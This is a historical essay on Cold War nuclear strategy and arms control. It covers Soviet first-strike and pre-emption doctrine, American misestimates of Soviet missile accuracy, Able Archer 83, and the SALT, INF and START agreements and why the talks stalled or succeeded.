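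Western readers of Soviet war plans have often confused a first strike with pre-emption. Pre-emption means attacking an enemy who is already preparing to launch, and the Soviet witnesses insisted that this was all they had planned for. Pre-emption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. American officials had come to think Soviet pre-emption was unlikely, which Hines considers one of their more dangerous errors. In a severe crisis, they might have put their own forces on higher alert as a precaution, without realising that this could trigger a Soviet attack.

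American war plans also contained a pre-emptive option. The National Security Archive notes that the plan of the early 1960s defined it as a response to unequivocal warning of an attack. Each side therefore intended to fire before the other could, and each relied on its warning being correct. A false warning might have led a government to start a nuclear war even if it had never planned an unprovoked attack.

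### Could the Soviet missiles have disarmed the United States?

Testimony about motives is more convincing when it matches the weapons, and Podvig compared it with the Soviet missiles of the 1970s. In 1981 American analysts estimated that two Soviet warheads aimed at each Minuteman silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos, but their estimate relied on exaggerated figures for Soviet accuracy.

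As a rough calculation, suppose that the attack would destroy 80 percent of the silos if half the warheads landed within 250 metres, the middle of the American range. If the radius is really 375 metres, the middle of the Soviet range, and everything else stays the same, the attack destroys only about 51 percent. Out of 1,000 silos, some 490 survive instead of 200. In 1985 American analysts revised their figure for the SS-19 from about 220 metres to about 390, close to the middle of the Soviet range.

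American analysts overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in two steps. Until 1976, most put the error radius of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles at about 470 metres. After Team B challenged them, they generally assumed 400. The Soviet figure was 650 to 700, so the original estimate was already too alarming and the revision made it worse. Then, in October 1977, the Soviets began testing improved versions. American analysts apparently mistook these for a new generation of missiles not expected until the 1980s, and assumed they had the accuracy predicted for that generation.

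American estimates of how well the Soviet missiles could survive were just as far out.

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure that the strongest silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch, in some estimates 15,000–25,000 | 1,500 |
| ICBM warheads in the 1980s | about 10,000 by 1988 | planned level of 6,200–6,500 |

In 1979 some 41 percent of Soviet silos could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. Podvig calculates that about 300 of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs could have survived an American first strike and been launched in retaliation. American analysts thought far more would survive, so they overestimated how many missiles Moscow would have left to threaten American cities after an exchange.

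Even an accurate Soviet force could not have disarmed the United States. In 1980 American intelligence judged that American bombers and submarines could destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value without the ICBMs. A presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft reported in 1983 that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. People who worried about a "window of vulnerability" usually replied that no president would dare use the remaining weapons on Soviet cities, because Moscow could then destroy American ones. But a Soviet leader would have had to risk his country on that restraint, and Brezhnev does not sound like someone who would have done so.

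Soviet spending on surviving an attack is better evidence of Soviet intentions. The Soviets worked on mobile missiles from the 1960s, despite repeated failures, and deployed the truck-mounted Topol in 1985. They designed guidance systems that could still launch a missile after a nuclear attack on its silo, and redesigned the electronics when tests showed that radiation would disable them. They also built radars and satellites to warn of an attack. They would have had less reason to pay for all this if they had been counting on a successful first strike.

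The interviews complicate Podvig's account of how the Soviets came to favour retaliation. Hines found that Grechko preferred building many missiles and striking first to investing in survival and accuracy. Grechko cancelled mobile missiles and delayed hardening silos, even though the leadership had decided in 1969 to build missiles that could survive. So for several years the man in charge of the Soviet forces held something like the view that Team B attributed to the whole leadership.

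The two bodies of evidence also overlap, because Kataev, whose papers Podvig used, was one of Hines's witnesses and helped him arrange several of the other interviews. The overlap matters more for evidence about motives than for flight-test results, since Kataev would have found it harder to distort a table of miss distances than a recollection.

### Were Soviet fears justified?

Soviet planners had good reason to worry about their ability to retaliate. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the missile forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that after a full-scale American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles. The missile forces' own institute put the figure at 10 percent. Podvig's estimate of 300 surviving ICBMs is about 21 percent. The Soviet figures may be lower because of the command system, since a surviving missile can't be used if the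 order to fire never arrives. Kalashnikov complained that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East.

The Soviets responded by building missiles that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. If an attack cut the ordinary lines of communication, one of these missiles would fly over the silos and broadcast the launch order. Designers later developed an automatic trigger, known as the Dead Hand, which would fire the command missiles when its sensors detected nuclear explosions. Leaders would have had to switch it on during a crisis, but after that, retaliation would not have required anyone to be alive. Kataev and a senior missile officer told Hines that the trigger was in service, but Danilevich and one of the trigger's designers said the Soviets had judged it too dangerous or rejected it.

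Green and Long argued in a 2017 article that Soviet leaders took American counterforce seriously and doubted that their ability to retaliate was secure. Hines's evidence supports them and fits American records from the 1970s, which show that officials deliberately sought a counterforce advantage. The Soviets were right that the United States was building weapons that could threaten their missiles and leaders, but wrong if they thought it had decided to use those weapons without provocation. Better information would have corrected the second belief but confirmed the first, and it might have left them almost as afraid.

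Yet even Kalashnikov's figure should have worried an American president. If it applied to the 1,400 ICBMs, 28 would still have launched, and the largest carried ten warheads each. Any American leader had to fear that the damage would be more than he could accept, even though Soviet leaders feared it might not be enough to deter.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared it might be cover for a real attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the White House, concluded that the fear had probably been genuine. It cited unusual Soviet military steps, such as putting some aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert, and thought the United States might unknowingly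 have brought relations close to disaster. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the near-miss is a myth. Drawing partly on records from the Soviet Union's allies, he found that Soviet commanders watched the exercise closely but did not expect an attack.

The alert alone doesn't settle the question, because a commander may take the same precautions whether he expects an attack or only wants to be ready for one. Hines's interviews make a general fear of an American first strike credible, but someone can believe that a rival is building first-strike weapons without expecting it to use them soon. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified records, quotes an interviewee who said that each side had badly misread the other's intentions, yet that war was never imminent between 1970 and 1987. That is one person's recollection, but it shows how both could be true. The alert and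 a general climate of fear are not enough to establish a near-miss, which would require evidence that Soviet leaders were considering pre-emption during those days in November.

### What the records cannot settle

Neither side in the American debate of the 1970s understood Soviet leaders very well. Team B correctly judged that they wanted superiority but wrongly thought they were confident of winning a nuclear war. Garthoff recognised that they wanted to avoid such a war, but he seems to have been too hopeful that they accepted parity. Both sides also assumed that Soviet weapons reflected a strategy, although according to Hines the defence industry built more of them than the armed services had asked for. Andrew Marshall, the official who sponsored Hines's study, was not entirely persuaded that the industry had so much influence.

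Historians have much less evidence about Soviet policy than about American. When Hines did his research, Soviet military and party documents from after 1963 were almost all closed, and several of the officials he interviewed or hoped to interview died before he finished. This imbalance can mislead, since proof of Soviet ambitions would not show that American motives were innocent. Jervis points out that nothing in Soviet archives could refute claims about what drove the United States.

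Even complete archives might not reveal what either government would have done if the other had behaved differently. Hines believes that the Soviet Union would have kept building weapons even if the United States had cut back its programmes, because the leadership wanted to get ahead and the factories needed the work. This is hard to reconcile with Jervis's hope that greater empathy could have produced more agreement on weapons. Hines has better evidence for the Brezhnev years, when the arms industry had the most influence. But his witnesses could only guess how their leaders would have responded to American restraint, and the industry's influence on policy depended partly on who was in charge.

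## What did the agreements of the 1970s limit?

Former officials may remember their own motives kindly, so it helps to compare their accounts with what their governments were prepared to give up in treaties. Between 1972 and 1979 the superpowers reached four agreements on long-range nuclear forces. These set tight limits on missile defences and loose limits on missile launchers. Only the 1979 agreement limited the number of warheads a missile could carry.

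### The terms

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of SALT I. One limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972) allowed each country to defend its capital and one field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each site. Neither country could defend the rest of its territory, or put defences at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. In a protocol of July 1974, each side gave up one of its two sites. The Soviet Union kept Moscow, and the United States kept the silos around Grand Forks, North Dakota.

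The other was the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, which the commentary in *Interim Agreement* (Aerospace Corporation, 2021) describes as essentially a holding action while the talks continued. Neither side could start building new fixed ICBM launchers. Each could add launchers on submarines, up to a limit, if it scrapped an equal number of older ones.

Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok in November 1974 and agreed on equal ceilings for a longer-lasting treaty. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed that treaty, SALT II, on 18 June 1979.

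| Agreement | United States | Soviet Union | What counted | What it left out | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 200 interceptors at two sites; after the 1974 protocol, 100 at one | Same | Interceptors, their launchers and radars | Defences against aircraft; up to 15 launchers at test ranges | Unlimited, with six months' notice to leave |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | 1,710 missile launchers, of which up to 710 on 44 submarines | About 2,360 missile launchers, of which up to 950 on 62 submarines | Launchers in service or under construction | Bombers, mobile ICBMs, MIRVs, accuracy | Five years |
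| Vladivostok, 1974 | 2,400 launchers and bombers; 1,320 missiles with MIRVs | Same | Missile launchers, heavy bombers and some bomber-launched missiles | Total warheads, payload, accuracy | A framework for a treaty to run from October 1977 to the end of 1985 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981; 1,320 with MIRVs or long-range cruise missiles, including at most 1,200 MIRVed missiles and 820 MIRVed ICBMs | Same | As at Vladivostok, but with cruise missiles counted by the bomber | Total warheads, accuracy, the Soviet Backfire bomber | To the end of 1985; never ratified |

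Negotiators counted launchers because satellites can photograph silos and submarines but cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites, radars and other instruments, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with those of the other side.

SALT II also included a rule for counting MIRVs. According to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, if a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs even once, every missile of that type counted as having them. The treaty also barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type. Each side could introduce one new type of ICBM, with at most ten warheads. Submarine missiles could carry at most 14.

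### More warheads on the same launchers

The ceilings on launchers held. In June 1979 the United States declared 1,710 missile launchers, the same number as in 1972, and the Soviet Union declared 2,348, about ten fewer than it had in 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, 1979).

The number of warheads grew sharply over the same years. Early in 1970, before the first MIRVs, the 1,710 American missiles could attack 1,710 separate targets. By the end of the decade, the ICBMs alone carried about 2,200 warheads. *Negotiating Primacy* reports that in 1980 ICBMs held 24 percent of American strategic warheads and submarines held 50 percent, which implies a total of roughly 9,000, with about 6,800 on missiles. American missiles could therefore attack about four times as many targets as in 1970.

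The Soviet Union started later and had no MIRVs in 1972, so its 2,360 launchers could hit about 2,360 targets. By June 1979 it had MIRVs on 608 ICBMs. If these carried about six warheads each, as Podvig's figures suggest, the Soviet ICBM force had around 4,400 warheads. American intelligence thought that ICBMs held 75 percent of Soviet strategic warheads in 1980, which would put the total at about 6,000.

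The freeze on launchers made MIRVs more dangerous, as Schelling recognised, because it held down the number of targets while the number of warheads rose. In 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1.5 ICBM warheads for every American silo, and by 1979 it had more than four. The American figure rose from about 0.65 per Soviet silo to 1.6. These are rough estimates, but the direction is clear. The Soviet increase helps to explain why American officials worried so much about their silos. But *Negotiating Primacy* argues that the omission of MIRVs favoured the United States, because the Soviet Union kept most of its warheads in silos and the United States did not.

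### Why SALT I left out MIRVs

In the spring of 1970, each side proposed a MIRV ban that the other was bound to refuse. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment, with inspectors on Soviet soil. It had already tested its own MIRVs, so a test ban would have stopped only the Soviets, who also rejected inspectors on principle. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. That ban would have let the Soviets catch up and would have been very hard to check from outside.

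Neither government tried hard to find a compromise. A state seeking advantage would want to protect its lead in this way, but a state seeking security might also refuse to stop while its rival kept testing, so the proposals alone don't show which the United States was seeking.

American conduct after the ABM Treaty is more revealing. The United States had justified its MIRVs partly as a way to penetrate a large Soviet missile defence, and the treaty removed that danger. The two governments even predicted in its preamble that limits on defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons. Yet the United States went on deploying MIRVs until it had them on 1,046 missiles. If it had been building them mainly in response to Soviet defences, it should have slowed down. Officials could still argue that they needed insurance in case the treaty collapsed, but 1,046 missiles seems excessive for that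 purpose when the Soviet Union was limited to 100 interceptors.

### Did Washington accept mutual vulnerability?

Some see SALT as a joint decision to live with mutual vulnerability. Their best evidence is the ABM Treaty, in which both governments agreed to leave nearly all their cities undefended. Schelling thought at the time that the 1972 agreements served the purpose of arms control well. By 1985 he believed that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued over numbers while accuracy and the number of warheads per target kept rising (Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*).

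American negotiators also spoke in terms of mutual vulnerability. On 9 May 1972 Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, told his Soviet counterparts that future talks should reduce the threats to both sides' retaliatory forces. He warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller offensive limits within five years.

But Smith did not decide what the United States would give up. In *Competitive arms control*, Maurer (2022) argues that American leaders used the talks largely to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was stronger. Using newly opened archives, he shows how Nixon, Kissinger and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, pursued this aim while making room for officials who wanted cooperation. *Negotiating Primacy* adopts his distinction between officials who sought advantage and those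 who sought cooperation. Smith and the secretary of state, William Rogers, wanted to limit MIRVs and missile defences because these weapons could undermine mutual vulnerability. Laird and others wanted to keep as much of the American lead in these technologies as they could. Nixon privately doubted that mutual vulnerability was stable, and never used the term "strategic stability" in a speech about SALT.

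Green reaches a similar conclusion using a theory about the Anglo-German naval race before 1914, in which a country's political system affects how well it can compete. In his view, Washington wanted to cap numbers and compete in technology. In the roundtable introduced by Mahnken, Sagan accepts that Washington used arms control in this way. But if Washington had also accepted mutual vulnerability, he adds, extra Soviet missiles should have been harmless and it could have let Moscow waste money on them, so the decade it spent trying to limit them is hard to explain.

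The Vladivostok papers support Maurer and Green. Sonnenfeldt and Lodal, who worked for Kissinger, prepared *SALT Fact Sheet* (1974) to explain the accord to newspaper editors. They pointed out that the United States was well ahead in accuracy, warheads and bombers, and should stay ahead in warheads over the next ten years. They added that the accord would not prevent it from putting a missile with three times the payload into its existing silos.

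The treatment of cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets, shows the same preference. The Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire* records that at Vladivostok the two sides agreed to count each missile carried by a bomber as one delivery vehicle if its range exceeded 600 kilometres. Moscow took this to include cruise missiles, in which the United States led, while Washington insisted that it meant only ballistic missiles. In SALT II the Soviets agreed to count the bomber instead, with an average of up to 28 cruise missiles on each. A country with its full 1,200 MIRVed missiles could still have 120 such bombers, carrying 3,360 cruise missiles. If each cruise missile had counted as a delivery vehicle, these alone would have exceeded the ceiling of 2,400.

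A protocol to SALT II also banned the deployment of long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea, but only until the end of 1981. The United States did not have its first land-based ones ready for Europe until 1983.

### Nixon's troubles at home

The competitive account better explains what the United States refused to limit than why it was negotiating at all. Cameron argues that the superpowers negotiated partly because both were weakened, at home and among their allies, as the public lost patience with the costs of the Cold War. Nixon felt this as early as August 1969, when the Senate split evenly over his missile defence programme and the vice president had to save it with his casting vote. Nixon therefore could not count on being able to build more defences or more missiles.

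In 1972, Nixon gave up a missile defence that Congress might not have funded. In return, he got a freeze on Soviet launchers, whose numbers Congress would not have paid to match. This was a good bargain for the United States whether or not he believed in mutual vulnerability, so the ABM Treaty is weaker evidence of his beliefs than it first appears.

*Special SALT BriefNotes*, briefing notes from May 1972, show how little the United States was giving up. It could not have a new missile submarine before the 1980s, or before 1978 with a crash effort, while the Soviet Union was building eight or nine a year. Only the Soviet Union, therefore, could have built new missile submarines during the five-year freeze.

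Paul Nitze represented the Pentagon at the talks. According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of him, Nixon and Kissinger wanted an agreement to improve relations with Moscow and help Nixon win re-election in 1972, and did not care about the details. If that is right, the terms owed less to strategy than Maurer believes. But the United States kept its technological leads free of tight limits under three presidents, which counts against the chapter's account, since an indifferent government would probably have given up one of those leads. Indifference better explains what was left unsettled in 1972, such as which missiles counted as "heavy".

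In Cameron's view, the superpowers shared an interest in preventing war and in keeping nuclear weapons out of other countries' hands, but the United States also had to convince its allies that it would defend them. New weapons helped it do so and also won over some of the sceptics at home. The superpowers therefore reached a real agreement about the risks of war while continuing to compete in technology. This seems the most plausible reading of Nixon's policy, although it may slightly overstate how deliberately the United States used the weapons as reassurance.

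### What Moscow wanted

Soviet leaders wanted the United States to treat them as equals, and the phrase "equality and equal security" appears in both the Vladivostok papers and SALT II. To them, equality required more than equal numbers, so they wanted compensation for American aircraft based near Soviet territory and for the nuclear forces of American allies. In 1972 they declared that they could build more submarines if those allies did, a claim the United States rejected.

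The Soviets did well in 1972. They got a ceiling on launchers about 38 percent above the American one, kept their heavy missiles and avoided a ban on mobile ICBMs. They also stopped an American missile defence that might have improved with time. Since the agreement did not limit MIRVs, they could put them on their large missiles as soon as they had the technology. The American delegation regretted that the Soviets would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile, and announced its own. In SALT II the Soviets got the SS-19 classed as a light missile.

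The unequal ceiling angered Congress, which asked that any future treaty give the United States equal numbers. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ford told Brezhnev at Vladivostok that he needed 2,400 for both sides to get the agreement through Congress. Brezhnev and Gromyko complained that the American position had hardened, but they accepted the figure. They also made a considerable concession by dropping their demand to count American aircraft based abroad.

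It is unclear whether Soviet leaders meant to stop at equality. Former officials told Hines that their leaders had sought superiority, and the treaties are consistent with that, because they allowed both sides to keep improving their weapons. Both governments accepted limits that did not restrict their main programmes, so on this evidence neither had clearly abandoned the pursuit of advantage.

### Why the Senate never approved SALT II

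Carter needed two thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and his opponents' main complaint was that it did not limit total throw weight, the combined payload a side's missiles can carry. In 1974 Soviet missiles had about twice the throw weight of American ones, although the two sides were roughly equal with bombers included. Nitze had warned during the talks that unless SALT corrected the imbalance, the United States would concede "the potential for a military and political victory" to Moscow if deterrence failed.

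SALT II capped the number of warheads on each type of missile, which reduced the value of extra payload. But it let the Soviet Union keep its heavy ICBMs and barred the United States from converting silos to hold any. Critics also objected that it did not count the Backfire, a bomber they thought could reach the United States. Brezhnev gave Carter only a written statement that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. The fear that Soviet missiles could destroy American silos rested on exaggerated estimates of the missiles' accuracy, so Soviet forces hurt the treaty's chances of ratification partly because Americans overestimated them.

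The treaty was in trouble before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. In November 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it by nine votes to six, short of the two-thirds majority it would need in the full Senate. Carter was unpopular, an election was a year away, and many senators wanted higher military spending before they would consider a treaty. After the invasion in late December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and it never voted. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, defeated him the following November.

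The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances of ratification for the time being, though the treaty may have lacked the votes anyway. The invasion did not change either side's missiles, but it made more Americans believe that the Soviet Union was an aggressor. Those who already believed this had always had a low opinion of the treaty.

The Soviet Union did not ratify SALT II either, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both countries honoured its terms until 1986, a year after it would have expired. However, because the treaty never entered into force, the Soviet Union did not have to get rid of 254 of the 2,504 launchers and bombers it had in June 1979 by the end of 1981.

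### What would have happened without the agreements?

The growth in warheads shows that the agreements did not stop the competition, but they may still have made it smaller. The fair comparison is with what the two countries would have built between 1972 and 1985 with the same technology, budgets and suspicions but no agreed limits.

The offensive limits probably had their greatest effect on Soviet submarines. *Special SALT BriefNotes* estimated that in five years the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines carrying more than 1,000 missiles. SALT I limited it to 62 submarines and 950 launchers. In 1979 it declared exactly 950 launchers, and it had cut its ICBM launchers by 220 since 1972. It built right up to the submarine launcher limit, so it would quite possibly have built more without the agreement. Moscow may not have intended to build more, as the notes acknowledge,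 and some of the old ICBMs were due for retirement anyway. But the figure of exactly 950 is hard to explain without the limit.

SALT II also affected American forces. Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, but when a new Trident submarine went to sea in 1985, he had an older missile submarine dismantled to stay under the limit of 1,200 MIRVed missiles.

SALT II's caps on warheads per missile may have mattered more than its limits on launchers. The largest Soviet ICBM could have carried well over ten smaller warheads, and the Soviet Union could have added them without building new silos. This kind of restraint is easy to overlook because it produces no visible change.

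Those who think the agreements limited little can point to what the two governments had already planned. Sonnenfeldt and Lodal reported that the Pentagon intended to have 1,450 MIRVed missiles by 1983, so the Vladivostok ceiling of 1,320 cut the plan by only about 9 percent. The accord put essentially no limit on planned American deployments of launchers and bombers. An editorial in Aviation Week (1974) concluded that both countries could do pretty much what they already contemplated, and the same issue reported that the United States would continue with the MX.

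Sonnenfeldt and Lodal also claimed that the accord would hold Soviet forces substantially below recent intelligence forecasts. Their draft had said only that it would "probably" do so, and they were writing to win public support. The forecasts were also unreliable. American analysts had underestimated the Soviet build-up of the 1960s, and they later expected far more Soviet ICBM warheads than Moscow planned. A ceiling can be well below an inflated forecast without restricting what Moscow planned to build. However, the gap between the forecasts and Soviet plans does not prove that SALT II had no effect, because those plans may have taken the treaty into account.

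Some historians go further and argue that SALT made the competition worse. *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* argues in its abstract that SALT I "spurred the arms race" and led to a sizeable build-up. A cap on launchers does give each side a reason to make each launcher more capable. But the United States deployed its first MIRVs two years before the agreement, and the Soviet Union was already developing its own. SALT I can be seriously criticized for failing to prevent the build-up, but there is much less evidence that it caused the build-up.

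The value of the ABM Treaty is the hardest to estimate. If both countries had built large defences, each would have had a strong reason to add more warheads. But the United States might not have built much more during the 1970s even without a treaty, because Congress had little enthusiasm for missile defence and voted to close the Grand Forks site soon after it opened. The treaty mainly helped by letting planners on both sides rule out a nationwide defence for years ahead, since the large radars needed for such a defence would take a long time to build and would be visible to satellites.

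The agreements probably left the Soviet Union with fewer launchers, and both sides with fewer warheads, than they would otherwise have had by 1985. The American reduction was modest until the last few years, and no agreement slowed the improvement in missile accuracy that most threatened each side's silos.

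## Why did negotiations fail in the early 1980s and succeed after 1986?

SALT covered weapons with which the superpowers could strike each other across oceans, but not Soviet missiles whose main targets were in Western Europe. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to replace these missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile and accurate and carried three warheads instead of one. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the SS-20 had a range of 5,000 kilometres, enough to reach Western Europe and, from bases further east, most of Asia.

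NATO ministers responded on 12 December 1979 with the dual-track decision. The United States would station 572 single-warhead missiles in Europe (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles). At the same time, it would offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. The ministers reasoned that the superpowers' long-range forces were now about equal, so a Soviet lead in Europe would leave a gap in the responses NATO could threaten. They said they wanted to avert an arms race in Europe and promised to withdraw 1,000 older American warheads.

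### Deadlock, 1981–1983

Moscow at first refused to talk unless NATO revoked its decision, but gave way in July 1980. On 18 November 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. The American missiles would not be deployed in Europe for another two years, whereas the Soviet missiles were already there.

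The Soviets wanted no new American missiles in Europe. They proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft for each side, with British and French forces counting towards the Western total. The United States had agreed with its allies that any deal would exclude those forces. On 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived, the Soviet delegation walked out.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), on long-range weapons, went no better. In May 1982 Reagan proposed to cut the warheads on each side's ballistic missiles by at least a third, with no more than half of the remainder on land-based ICBMs. Since the Americans already kept most of their missile warheads on submarines, only the Soviets would have had to rebuild their forces to meet the ICBM limit.

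The Soviet proposal was just as one-sided. It would have banned cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres and allowed each side only four to six of its newest missile submarines. These limits would have stopped programmes in which the United States was ahead. The Soviets left these talks too in December 1983, a month after the Able Archer exercise.

By then the negotiations faced another obstacle. On 23 March 1983 Reagan had announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for missile defences based partly in space. He hoped that such defences would eventually eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. The new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said that they would enable the United States to strike first.

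A missile defence could look like part of an attack because it would be far more useful to the side that struck first. Suppose the United States could shoot down 1,500 warheads. If the Soviet Union struck first with 6,000 warheads, 4,500 would still get through. If the United States struck first and 300 Soviet ICBMs survived with six warheads each, only 300 of their 1,800 warheads would get through. Even 300 would be a catastrophe, and this example leaves out Soviet submarines.

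### From Reykjavik to START I

The two governments resumed talks in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. They agreed to treat missiles in Europe, long-range weapons and space weapons as connected. Moscow insisted it would cut its missiles only if the United States accepted limits on SDI.

Gorbachev weakened this condition step by step. In November 1985 he accepted the American target of a 50 percent cut in long-range arms. The following May he stopped demanding a complete ban on space weapons and asked instead that both sides stay in the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years.

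In October 1986 Gorbachev met Reagan in Reykjavik, Iceland, and reduced this to ten years, provided the United States kept its research on space-based defences in the laboratory. He also agreed to cut the Soviet Union's heaviest ICBMs, the SS-18s, from 308 to 154. On the last day the two men appeared to agree in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons. But Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory, and the meeting ended without a joint statement.

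Much of what Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed at Reykjavik survived. They had agreed on a global ceiling of 100 intermediate-range warheads each, with none in Europe. On 28 February 1987 the Soviet Union said it would sign a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles without waiting for a deal on SDI. In July Gorbachev accepted a complete ban that also covered shorter-range missiles.

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each side allowed the other's inspectors onto its territory. By the deadline of June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The gap in warheads was wider. Of the 1,939 counted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington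 Summit*, only 364 were on the American missiles it listed as deployed. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* points out that the superpowers had never before agreed to reduce their arsenals.

START took nearly four more years. In September 1989 the Soviets dropped their demand for new limits on missile defence, and on 31 July 1991 Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed START I. The table gives the main ceilings from the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, except for the throw-weight limit, which comes from the Federation of American Scientists' web summary, *START* (1991).

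| What START I limited | Ceiling for each side |
|---|---|
| ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| Warheads, as the treaty counted them | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs, which only the Soviet Union had | 1,540, on 154 missiles |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 |
| Total throw weight of ballistic missiles | 3,600 metric tons |

The two sides had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to make the reductions, and the treaty was to last for 15.

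The real number of warheads could be well above the 6,000 allowed. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry 20, so 150 such bombers could carry 3,000 warheads and count as only 1,500. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one. The Soviets had similar rights but were less able to use them. A Soviet analysis estimated that the United States could deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380. American officials thought the gap could be larger, at 9,500 to 7,000.

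### Did Gorbachev reassure the Americans?

Gorbachev may have broken the deadlock by showing that the Soviet Union no longer wanted an advantage, through concessions that a government seeking one would have been unlikely to make. If this explanation is right, the record should show that American officials became less suspicious after his largest concessions and offered more in return.

Gorbachev seems to have been the kind of leader who could send such a signal. In May 1987 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that parity was enough to protect the country because any attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. If the Soviet Union started counting rifle against rifle, he said, it could forget about building socialism. Michael Krepon wrote that Gorbachev was willing to pay for agreements "in a currency he didn't believe in". Giving up extra missiles was a small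 sacrifice for him, but a leader who wanted superiority would have been unwilling to make it.

The Soviet Union gave up about two missiles for each American one under the INF Treaty, but this was weaker evidence that it had stopped seeking an advantage than it appears. SS-20s could not reach most of the United States, whereas the American missiles in Europe threatened Soviet command posts, so even a Soviet leader who still wanted an advantage might have accepted the trade.

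The troop cuts were harder to explain away. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would reduce the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. These were the forces that had most alarmed Western governments. But RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, reads the cuts as a sign both of commitment to reform and that the economy could no longer support the army. The Soviet government might have made the same cuts to save money, without changing its aims.

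The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Gorbachev announced the troop cuts a year after the INF Treaty, so they cannot account for it. In START, the United States made two of its more important concessions in March 1988, three months after that treaty. It said it might allow mobile ICBMs, and it raised the number of warheads it would count for each cruise-missile bomber from six to ten. This fits the idea that Gorbachev's concessions were building trust. But after he announced the troop cuts in December 1988, a much larger gesture, the Soviets again made most of the concessions. Bush's officials argued that the United States should continue its weapons programmes because nobody knew how Soviet reform would turn out. Gorbachev may have made Washington more willing to sign a treaty, but he did little to improve its terms for the Soviet Union.

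### Did pressure force Moscow to concede?

Many Americans credit the success after 1986 to Reagan's military build-up, which they think the failing Soviet economy could not match. If they are right, Soviet concessions should have grown as American weapons arrived and the Soviet economy weakened, and Washington should have had to give little in return.

The INF Treaty fits this well. The Soviets rejected the zero option while the American missiles were still only planned, and accepted a broader version once they were in place. NATO had said in 1979 that serious negotiations required a commitment to deploy the missiles. The later stages of START fit too. Gorbachev said in February 1988 that his economic reforms could not succeed without a significant cut in military spending. In the summer of 1991 he hurried to settle the last disputes over START because he hoped for aid from the G-7, the group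 of rich democracies, at its London meeting.

The Soviets walked out of the talks in 1983, when the American missiles started to arrive, but made concessions three years later, when more were arriving. Pressure alone cannot explain this change. The most obvious difference is that the Soviet Union had a new leader.

Archie Brown, a British political scientist who has written extensively about Gorbachev, rejects the idea that Moscow had no choice. In Rorotoko's *The Cold War* (2026), a collection of short answers by scholars, he points out that the Soviet Union had been roughly equal to the United States militarily since the early 1970s and still was in 1985. It had been much weaker when it took over Eastern Europe in the late 1940s, and for most of that time only the United States had nuclear weapons. Brown accepts that the Soviet economy lagged behind, but says that the defence industry was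 the great exception and that Soviet leaders had long considered parity worth the cost. He argues that it would be strange if military weakness had forced them to make concessions only after they had caught up.

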